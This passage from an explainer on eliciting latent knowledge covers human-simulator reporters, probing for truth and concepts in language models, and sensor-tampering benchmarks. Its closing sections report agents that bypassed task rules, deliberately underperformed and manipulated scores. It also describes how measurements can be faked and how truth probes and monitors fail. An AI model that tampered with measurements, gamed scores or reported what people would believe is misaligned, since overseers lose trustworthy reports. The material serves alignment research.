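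They also considered penalising the human simulator for being too versatile. It works with any predictor that produces the right sensor readings, while a direct translator depends on the internal details of one predictor. However, a bad reporter can memorise what its predictor should look like, spot-check a few details before each answer, and output nonsense if they don't match, so that it too works with only one predictor. In the Game of Life there is little to memorise, since three short rules govern any number of cells. But a predictor must also represent which starting states are likely, and in our world that would include everything it had learned about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this extra complexity is enough to make the penalty work, but they don't regard the matter as settled.

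### Do the assumptions hold for neural networks?

The predictor in the appendix has no variables between single cells and counts. A neural network that had to track gliders would benefit from computing something like "glider here" once and reusing it. The direct translator could then read that value, and its complexity wouldn't depend on how many cells a glider has. The appendix excludes this case by assumption, so the comparison could come out differently for a network that had learned objects of its own.

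The patterns might also have a shorter description than a list of their cells. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter could leave part of the definition open. If the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks, the reporter might specify only that diamond is some rare configuration of quarks that is hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle, then search for a function of the predictor's variables that fits. A few facts may be enough to single out diamond, so this description could take far less information to store than the whole configuration or the whole human model.

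But the search has to exclude the human simulator, which fits people's beliefs about diamonds very well, and nobody knows whether a simple restriction would do this. A translator can also match human expectations while conveying nothing about the world. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives the example of a translator that maps every state of the world to an empty grid, which people would correctly expect to stay empty.

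Another simplification in the appendix may make the problem look easier than it is. The appendix counts a complete model of human reasoning toward the human simulator's complexity, but a predictor of the real world would need a good model of people anyway, and the reporter could reuse it. This is the main concern in the forerunner. A system that has to learn both the world and how people describe it needs only a few more bits to connect them through the sensor readings. Training might then favor the human simulator even when the objects are quite small. Christiano and colleagues leave such reuse out of their main argument because preventing it wouldn't stop a reporter from building its own model of people.

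The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from "simplest" or "fastest" to "what gradient descent finds". ARC's pseudocode measures complexity by the sum of the squared weights, which is easy to compute but isn't the length of a program. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that intuitions about short or fast programs are almost always a poor guide to large, randomly initialised networks. The commenter thinks the most important factor is how likely a function is under the distribution from which training draws its starting weights. If so, we can learn little about any particular network by counting the bits in `convert_pattern`. That weakens the case both for expecting a human simulator and for expecting a complexity penalty to prevent one.

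### Finding gliders by their cause

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later tried a different method on the Game of Life in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, which describes scientists with two sensors, A and B. Each sensor watches one cell, and the two cells are 25 apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later about 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that an object, which they call a glider, travels from A to B, but they don't know what it consists of.

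The scientists train a model that reproduces this correlation, then look for why it does so. Treating all cells as independent doesn't explain the correlation. A better explanation is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, meet no obstacle, and pass both sensors, A and B. When both sensors fire in a new case, the scientists can check whether, inside the model, the five cells appeared and nothing got in their way. A human simulator can't make this check, because it looks only at the sensor readings. In a 2022 reply to a reader of the post, Paul Christiano says the scientists don't have to understand the explanation or learn the rules of the game, but they do need methods that examine the model's internals.

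Patterns other than gliders can occasionally produce the same readings, for example an "acorn", a small pattern whose debris spreads in all directions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first hoped that the *simplest* explanation of the correlation would leave such cases out. ARC thinks this works better than other ways of penalising reporters, but not always, so it instead asked whether *any* explanation covers nearly all of the correlation in training but not the new case. In the example, an explanation involving only gliders still covers 99.99% of the correlation, so this test flags a case produced by an acorn.

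Unfortunately, the method also flags a real glider with an unusual origin. A glider gun is a pattern that emits a stream of gliders. If none appeared in training, the usual explanation, in which gliders form by chance at the start, doesn't account for the gliders it emits. The scientists wanted to know whether there was a glider, but they learn only that something was out of the ordinary, which ARC says would not solve ELK. ARC suggests looking instead for the *latest* common cause of the two firings, which would be the glider in flight, however it arose. ARC had not made this idea precise and wasn't sure that it would work.

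## Do trained models contain counterparts of human concepts?

ARC's Game of Life example leaves out the possibility that the predictor has learned the concept of a glider. Researchers have begun to test whether networks learn such concepts and whether these are the ones people have words for, though the question is partly theoretical.

### Why different minds might share concepts

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason for optimism. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that argues against the hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on them. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* points out that this strong claim applies even to aliens and superintelligences. If the hypothesis is true, nothing fundamental stops researchers from finding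 familiar concepts inside a model far more capable than they are.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more limited result. They describe two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. The result concerns when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

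Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, and Alice's variable Λ is the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads. The answer depends on two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once you know the bias, you can learn nothing more about one batch from the other. Redundancy means that you can recover the bias from either batch alone. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly and redundancy approximately, since 1,000 flips are enough to estimate it to within about 0.03. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

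Bob might think about the coin's shape and weight distribution, and never about its bias. The theorem assumes only that his variable also satisfies mediation, meaning that it accounts for everything the two batches have in common. Either batch reveals the bias, so the bias is one of the things they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it, at least approximately.

The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use the complete record of either batch as his hidden variable, since the two batches are independent once you know everything about one of them. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if it can be recovered from each batch alone.

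The theorem still holds when the conditions are only approximately true. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a simpler quantity, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which came up more often (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits, and the same bound applies to any variable that Bob could use.

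None of this shows that a given human concept is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist, and they assume that both agents divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. The theorem also guarantees only that a translating function exists, and that function could be too complicated for anyone to find. The agents would still have to do what Wentworth and Lorell call "the hard work" of figuring out which words refer to which latents.

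### The diamond when every camera is fooled

"The diamond is in the room" looks like a good candidate for a natural latent. Suppose the vault has two cameras, and use the owner's earlier numbers, a 90% chance that the diamond stays and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trick. The trick now makes both cameras show a diamond whatever is on the pedestal. Without a trick, each camera shows what is there.

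The conditions nearly hold. If a camera shows a diamond, the owner can be about 99.99% sure that there is one, and if it shows an empty pedestal, the diamond is gone. On average, one camera leaves about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, far less than in the coin example. Mediation fails by a similarly small amount. If the owner knows that the diamond is gone, camera 2 has a 0.1% chance of showing one, but that chance rises to 100% if camera 1 shows one.

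However, these errors are averages over everything that might happen, and tampering is so rare that it has almost no effect on them. Another variable, "the cameras show a diamond", which a human simulator would use, meets both conditions exactly. The two variables are nearly interchangeable on ordinary footage, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to use the one the owner cares about instead of the other.

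Under the plan in which the trick is certain to work, the predictor assigns a 2% chance to the diamond still being there, but both cameras will show a diamond either way. The readings are constant, so mediation holds trivially. Redundancy fails completely, because neither reading provides any information about the diamond.

A defender of natural abstractions can reply that the cameras are the wrong observations to use. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are instead the state of the room now and an hour later. You could determine from either one whether a diamond was there, even if nobody was filming. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example, in which part of a system's state almost certainly persists while everything else gets scrambled. The persistent part is an approximate natural latent. A predictor that models the room in this much detail has to represent the diamond in some form.

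This reply seems right about the concept, but the theorem no longer applies directly. It requires the owner and the predictor to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and under this plan their predictions about what is in the room differ. Their predictions might match for ordinary rooms, and the concept they share there might carry over to this one, but that is an additional assumption. Training on footage also favors representing the room only to the extent that the room affects the footage.

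### How alien could a model's concepts be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects very little overlap between an AI's concepts and human ones. In item 33 of his list of "lethalities", his reasons for thinking that advanced AI would kill everyone, he writes that an AI doesn't have thoughts built from the concepts people use and "is utterly alien on a staggering scale".

Wentworth quotes this passage in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects alien ontologies at least "in the places which matter". Wentworth says that if he changed his mind on this point and followed the implications through, his views about AI would look basically like Yudkowsky's.

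The qualification about "places which matter" makes the dispute hard to settle, because a model could share people's concepts of chairs and diamonds and still plan a robbery in terms that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues also worried about this kind of messy mismatch.

Wentworth and Lorell cite everyday evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already have most of the concept. Neural networks seem to contain a lot of interpretable structure, and researchers can merge parts of different networks successfully. But the evidence from language models is weaker than it looks, because they learn from text that people wrote and could hardly predict it without representing human concepts, whether or not those concepts are natural. Networks that have never seen human language provide a better test.

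### Othello in the wrong colours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of GPT to continue lists of moves, to test whether the network represented the state of the board even though its input contained only moves.

Researchers used probes to find out. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes 64 probes, each a small two-layer network that classified one square of the board as black, white or blank. These probes recovered the board with high accuracy, but linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, did poorly. This left some doubt, because a more flexible probe may compute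 the answer itself instead of extracting one already present in the activations.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this happens because the network represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is, as "mine" or "yours". Linear probes worked very well when researchers used these labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracy rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last three. It also suggests that the network uses this scheme because a player needs to know which discs are theirs to find a legal move, and the actual colour doesn't matter.

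The translation is short, since a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. The linear probe failed because it computes a weighted sum, which can't reverse the meaning of one variable according to the value of another. This is a mild ontology mismatch, in which the network had the information but represented it in different terms from those the researchers used.

The 2023 work also showed that the network uses these representations. By adding and subtracting vectors, researchers could change the network's internal representation of the board and control which moves it predicted. In this small domain, a network trained without human language learned something close to the human concept.

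Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) complicate this picture in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which tests what a trained network relies on when it learns a new task from little data. They gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on a few labelled games, and repeated this with new labels. A network that relied on the board should give two games the same label if they lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, and one without that earlier training scored 0.71. On a companion test of whether different boards get different labels, the transformer with earlier training did worse, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

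The trained networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the incorrect board had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board for its original training task.

This is compatible with a probe that is 99.5% accurate. As Vafa and colleagues point out, many different descriptions of a situation may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which of them the network relies on. The editing experiments are better evidence of that, but only for predicting moves, and answering questions as a reporter is a new task.

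### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to training a reporter. They simulated planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions, about 20 billion tokens. The model predicted the orbits of solar systems it hadn't seen almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. For orbits from our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as training data. The model's answers for the rest were poor. To see what rule it might be following, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is

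F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't include the distance at all. A comparison model that received the masses, velocities and relative positions directly gave answers from which the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

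So a model can predict extremely well without a usable counterpart of a concept that physicists consider basic. Its concepts may still be human ones, since Johannes Kepler predicted orbits from their geometry decades before Newton explained them, and the model may have done something similar. The test is also rather demanding. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the positions may contain little of the information the model needed.

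*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the force fails to emerge and describes the reason as unclear. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network did recover Newton's law from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. For ELK, the diamond is probably more like a planet's position than the force on it, since the predictor can hardly predict footage without tracking objects. Abstract concepts that play no direct part in prediction seem less likely to have counterparts in the model.

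### Is there a direction for truth?

A more ambitious approach is to look for a representation of truth itself. If a language model consistently represented true statements differently from false ones, one probe could answer any question that people could put into a sentence. Researchers often call the pattern such a probe detects a "truth direction", because a linear probe measures activations along one direction in a high-dimensional space.

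*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method for finding this direction without labels, contrast-consistent search. The probe gives a probability p⁺ to a statement and p⁻ to its negation, and training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises probabilities near one half. Truth satisfies both terms because exactly one of the two sentences is true, and the hope was that few other features would.

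Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this hope was mistaken. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a country. The probe assigns 1 to the statement and 0 to its negation if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't, without learning anything about truth. In their experiments, unsupervised methods tended to find whatever feature was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues also expected later unsupervised methods to have trouble telling a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating, which is essentially the problem of the human simulator.

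Labels help researchers find counterparts of human concepts in a model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob appeared in the prompt. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the correct answer from the activations even when the model's output was wrong. This is encouraging, but the researchers had introduced the mistakes themselves and knew the correct answers.

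Later studies have mostly tested how well truth probes work beyond the cases used to train them. They usually report a score called AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements generalised well to question answering. Other results are less reassuring and suggest that a probe can pick up several things instead of truth.

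A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect whether the words in a sentence belong together. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probe at layer 4 was almost perfect on these sentences. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", as you would expect if they had learned to detect matching cities and countries. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of sentence.

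Probes also had more trouble detecting truth when the model had to count. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 when the list had five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Merely asking the model whether a statement was correct changed the truth direction, and for simple facts the new direction was almost at right angles to the original. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that truth might be encoded in a way that linear probes miss.

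Another candidate is what the listener expects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They also built two harder datasets. In one, a user who claims expertise states a preferred answer, and the model abandons its earlier answer to agree. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and a true one counts as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on both.

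The labels in the second dataset are reversed, so a probe that tracked the truth should score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations, as a human simulator would, should score near 1. A score near chance suggests that these probes tracked neither reliably.

Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so they don't conclude that the model lacks a general representation of truth. A direction that works across the datasets exists, but training on a single kind of case usually fails to find it. Pooling the datasets requires labels for the difficult kinds of case, which ELK assumes people don't have. When they pushed the model's activations along the general direction, its answers got slightly worse, so the model may not be using that direction to produce them.

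### Probes that follow the conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied probes for "factuality" in the 27-billion-parameter Google model Gemma 3. In a warm-up experiment, the user said it was opposite day and told the model to give the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, the probe's readings had reversed, and false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

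This could have been a fault of the probe, which might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe that included opposite-day examples with the correct labels. It was more robust, but other conversations still reversed its readings, including one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The readings flipped for questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8% at the start to zero after the conversation, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

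Replaying a script that another model had written had a similar effect to a conversation the model produced itself. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Asking for a science-fiction story about similar subjects changed the readings much less. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, rather than its beliefs really changing.

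If they are right, the probe was detecting what the current character would assert. Its designers had tested it in one kind of case where truth and behaviour differ, but it failed in another. The study used only a few conversations, but the effect was stronger in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 12-billion one and nearly absent in the smallest, so it may not disappear as models improve.

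Another problem is that a reply's wording alone can help predict whether it is a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Some of these denials are honest, but others count as lies because the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer. In one dataset for Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of this kind. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using the model's internals.

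They removed this shortcut by comparing only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of Llama's replies, 78 were lies and 112 were honest denials. Directions derived by having the model play honest and deceptive characters mostly did no better in this comparison than random directions. They then built a "knowledge direction" from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth.

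This is some of the better evidence that a model's activations record what it knows, because the replies were worded identically. But the questions differed, and a program given only their text could correctly classify them as answerable or unanswerable 95% of the time, and 86% of the time on a later set of more closely matched pairs. The direction might therefore partly reflect the kind of question asked.

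Probes can also label a statement true or false when it is neither. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes with only those two categories often make this error with confidence. Probes with a third category did considerably better.

### What a model can put into words

The studies above start with a concept and look for it in the model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started with the model's whole vocabulary instead. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, using a method they call the Jacobian lens. For every token in the vocabulary (a word or a piece of one), the method estimates how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later. Averaging these estimates over 1,000 prompts removes most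 of the effects specific to a single context and gives a direction in activation space for each token.

These directions often reveal concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. For example, when the model copied an unrelated sentence after being told to evaluate 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model relies on these directions when it reports what it is thinking. They asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of its internal representation of that item with the corresponding part for another item. Swapping the component that the lens could express in words put the new item among the model's top five candidate answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder. Yet the component that the lens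 could express made up a median of only 6–7% of the variance in a concept's representation, and never more than 10% of the variance in the activations overall.

The other 90% may also include familiar concepts, because the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a familiar idea may take several words to express. Some of the remainder is probably grammar and bookkeeping. Still, the result shows that a model can represent far more about a concept than it can readily report.

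One experiment is close to the original idea of latent knowledge. The researchers gave the model a passage set in the past and asked it either to predict the next word or to say when the events took place. Its predictions respected the past tense, so it must have represented the tense somehow. But the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked about the time of the events. The question seems to have prompted the model to put something it was already using into a form it could report. We would hope for the same from a question about the diamond, although here the model had learned the word and its use from human text.

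### What a successful probe leaves open

In every probing experiment that worked, the researchers chose the concept and could label examples of it. They could work out the Othello board from the moves, and they knew whether Paris was in France. These labels let them notice when a probe failed on negations or on opposite day. The owner of the vault has such labels only for the easy set. A probe that is 100% accurate there may have found either "the diamond is in the room" or "a person would think the diamond is in the room", and the failures described above show that similar confusions occur in practice.

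Researchers can make the second reading less likely by testing situations in which truth and belief differ, as Ying and colleagues did with expectations. But each test rules out only one wrong concept, which somebody had to think of first. Lampinen and colleagues had trained their probe to work on opposite day, and the chakra conversation still reversed it.

The choice of concept also limits what these experiments can show about Yudkowsky's view. A probe for a human concept could succeed even if the model relied mostly on concepts that people lack, as long as the model also represented the human one. Nobody can train a probe for a concept they don't have, so the published successes don't show what share of a model's computation uses familiar concepts. Failed probes are just as hard to interpret, since the linear probes for black and white failed on a network that tracked the colour of nearly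 every disc. Researchers found the right labels because they knew the rules of Othello well enough to guess what a player would need to track.

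## What does the question mean once the sensors have been tampered with?

As long as the camera works, "the diamond is in the room" and "it looks as if the diamond is in the room" are either both true or both false. Once the sensors have been tampered with, one can be true while the other is false, which is why Christiano and colleagues use sensor tampering as their main test case.

It also helps that people can easily understand the right answer even when they can't understand how the sensors were tampered with. Christiano and colleagues point out that people know what it means for a camera not to show what is really happening. They add that whether the picture is accurate is a fact about the outside world, so nobody has to decide what the AI was "trying" to do or whether it was "lying".

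### Two questions about the same footage

The owner could ask "Is the diamond there?" or "Does the video show what is happening?" If someone has stolen the diamond and hidden the empty pedestal behind a screen, the answer to both is "no". In other cases the answers differ:

| What happened | Is the diamond there? | Does the video show what is happening? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| The robber put up a screen and took the diamond | No | No |
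| The robber left a glass replica on the pedestal | No | Yes |
| The robber put up a screen, then fled without the diamond | Yes | Probably not |

With the replica, the camera works perfectly but films a piece of glass. The last case is harder because the picture happens to be accurate but would look the same if the diamond were gone. "Show" normally implies that the picture depends on what is in the room, so "no" seems the better answer, though someone could reasonably say "yes".

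The question about the video covers everything in the picture, including things the owner never thought to ask about. But to answer it, a direct translator has to find something in the predictor that corresponds to a sensor working properly, which is probably harder than finding what corresponds to the diamond. A cautious owner could ask both questions and accept a plan only if both answers were "yes", though this would occasionally reject a plan that kept the diamond safe. It wouldn't help against a human simulator, which answers "yes" to both whenever the tampering is good enough to fool a person.

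### From a broken camera to a controlled brain

Christiano and colleagues ultimately care about people more than diamonds. They imagine that powerful AI is looking after humanity and that the sensors show people living happy, healthy lives. They then list ways this picture could be false, from tampering with the sensors to manipulating people's minds. Each relies on a different human concept, some much less clear than others.

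The data may not come from the camera. To ask about this, the owner needs the concept of a recording *coming from* a camera, which anyone who has wondered whether a clip is genuine already has. The concept is slightly less clear for cameras whose software sharpens the picture and fills in missing detail. Alternatively, the photodetectors, which register light, may have failed. The owner then needs the concept of a working instrument. Failure is a matter of degree, since any sensor has some noise, but a camera that shows people in an empty room has clearly failed.

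The camera may work but point at a video of a person. The difference between a thing and a picture of it is one of the clearest distinctions people make. It becomes less clear only in odd cases, such as a screen showing a live view of the people standing behind it.

The camera may also be filming automata built to look like people. The video then shows exactly what is in front of the camera, so asking whether it shows what is happening no longer helps. The owner has to ask whether the figures are human beings. The answer is obvious for a machine with motors under its skin, but less obvious for one grown from human cells.

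If the people are actors trained to look happy, even the objects in the scene are what they seem. The owner needs the concept of happiness, which people can fake and a camera can't record. This concept soon becomes hard to apply, because people also pretend to be happy in ordinary life, and an actor may enjoy the work. It may also be harder to find in the predictor. To predict the footage, the predictor has to represent whatever makes the actors smile, such as their training, but it may not need to represent how they feel.

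In the last case, the original people are still there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons. The owner wants to know whether these people are thinking and acting for themselves. The answer is surely "no" if computers run the whole brain, but it is much less clear if they run only a few neurons. Some patients have electrodes in their brains to control a tremor, and we don't usually say that somebody else is living their lives.

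The vault example tests only the first few of these concepts, because a diamond can be fake but can't be happy or pretend to be. For the rest, Christiano and colleagues ask why the scene looks normal rather than trying to define "human" or "happy". In each false version, it looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way. A moving picture could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their business only if someone made it do so. Christiano and colleagues don't need the reporter to explain the trick, and would even accept "it just happened by chance", as long as the reporter doesn't claim that the ordinary story is true.

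### The robber who waits

Tampering also suggested a way to penalise the human simulator. The predictor works out what is happening before it produces the video, so a reporter that relies on the finished video is suspect. Christiano and colleagues propose letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal values to read, then penalising it for all the computation that produced them. This is like attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring one that branches off early. They also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat the predictor's computation itself.

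Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor uses one unit of computation to simulate each minute of an hour in the vault. At minute 20, a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond. At minute 50, the screen rips, and anyone watching can see that something is wrong. Someone asks whether the diamond was in the room at minute 21. The direct translator can answer "no" after 21 units. The human simulator needs all 60, because a clue at any point in the hour could change what a viewer concludes about minute 21. The penalty on computation therefore favours the direct translator, which reports honestly.

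The breaker responds with a more careful robber. At minute 10, he rigs the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens, leaving no clue that anyone will ever find. At minute 40, he takes the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Someone asks whether the diamond is in the room at minute 41.

The direct translator needs 41 units, because the robber might still take nothing. But by minute 10 it is settled that everyone will think the diamond is safe, because either he takes nothing or he takes it and nobody notices. A reporter can therefore save computation by stopping as soon as it finds a good argument that the diamond will be there *or* that people will believe it is. This reporter outputs "safe" after 10 units, half an hour before the theft.

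Training doesn't punish this shortcut, because what people believe is always correct in the training cases. If the shortcut saves time in those cases, the penalty can favour a reporter that uses it. Christiano and colleagues note that even without a robber, the vault's own plan might tamper with the camera in this way, since that could be the only kind of tampering that makes the reporter answer "safe".

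The proposal is still partly useful. When nobody's beliefs are settled early, the fastest reporter may have to do what the direct translator does, so a bad reporter might contain an honest one mixed with shortcuts. If researchers knew the shortcuts, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with them, then remove the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties would usually force bad reporters into this form. Even then, researchers generally wouldn't know the shortcuts in advance.

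The argument for the penalty also depends on the predictor working through events roughly in order. If a network predicted the footage early, based on how such scenes usually end, a human simulator could use that prediction and would lose much less by waiting for it.

### Measurement tampering as a benchmark

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built an experimental version of the vault problem. They created four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether some outcome occurred. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements are always right. In the untrusted part, sometimes all the measurements are positive even though the outcome didn't occur. Roger and colleagues call these cases fake positives, to distinguish them from real positives, where the measurements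 are positive and the outcome did occur.

In the vault dataset, each case is a short Python program. A list called the vault starts with a Diamond object in it, a "protector" and a "robber" each run code, and the program prints the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its contents. In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has overwritten the other two measurements so that they always indicate a diamond. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs for training. Of the untrusted programs, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real ones, so the diamond is missing in one in five of those where all three measurements indicate a diamond.

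The researchers first trained a small language model to predict the measurements, then tried to get it to distinguish real positives from fake ones without showing it any true labels from the untrusted part of the data. Their most promising technique looks for failed tampering. For example, if someone hacks only one of two cameras, the footage from the two will disagree. So they trained a probe to separate untrusted cases whose measurements disagree from trusted cases, hoping it would group successful tampering with failed tampering.

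| Dataset | Measurements | What decided the truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Whether a Diamond object is in the list | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks, according to GPT-4 | GPT-4's answer on whether the money is really there | The probe for botched tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
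| Text properties | GPT-4's answers to three questions about a rewritten text | GPT-4's answer on whether the original met a condition | The same probe beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 tests of a program | Reference solutions, mostly written by GPT-4 | No technique did better than the baselines |

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the true labels. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the techniques came to it in the vault. They write in their discussion that some almost matched it, but in their results section that none came close. On the stories, some probes trained only on trusted cases scored well below chance, meaning they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

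Looking for botched tampering is also of limited use when someone other than the AI attacks the sensors. If a robber tries to hack the cameras and the vault stops him, there may be as much evidence of an attempt as if he had succeeded.

Roger and colleagues considered tampering the best place to start on ELK, because it is important and has structure that a detector can exploit. For example, people who use an AI to run a power plant mostly need to know whether the AI is generating electricity or hacking the meters and buying electricity from elsewhere. A good tampering detector would help much less with alignment research if people couldn't judge any of the research's measurable intermediate results.

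The datasets leave the hardest part of ontology mismatch untested, because the researchers defined the true outcome themselves. In the vault, the diamond counts as safe if a Diamond object is in the list. It would count as safe even if a robber took the original object and left another Diamond, though the owner might disagree. A model that follows the code has to keep track of what is in the list, so its ontology contains nearly the same concept as the rule. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when nobody can write such a rule. In the stories, one language model's answers are treated as the truth, so a perfect score means agreeing with that model.

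The vault test also doesn't distinguish the owner's two questions, so a high score doesn't reveal which concept the model has learned. Roger and colleagues removed cases in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even if the diamond were gone. A tampering detector and a diamond detector disagree in these cases, as when the robber puts up a screen and flees. The researchers left these cases out because, in practice, either detector could remove the incentive to tamper.

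Nothing in these datasets tried to evade detection, because the researchers built the tampering into fixed examples. They trained small models instead of asking a large one because they expected that a large model asked about a hard case would probably answer with "humans think there is a diamond". Nobody has written text that pairs the question with an answer beyond human understanding.

### Agents that cheat

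In more recent datasets, AI agents do the tampering themselves. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, released MALT, a collection of 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. It includes 103 cases in which agents bypassed or ignored a task's rules without anyone prompting them to. The best monitors, language models that read the records, reached an AUROC of 0.96 at detecting this behavior and 0.91 at detecting deliberate underperformance. METR had prompted almost all of the underperformance.

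*RewardHackingAgents* (2026) covers agents that build machine-learning models. It distinguishes changing how the score is calculated or reported from using test data the agent wasn't supposed to see, and it logs which files an agent changes and opens.

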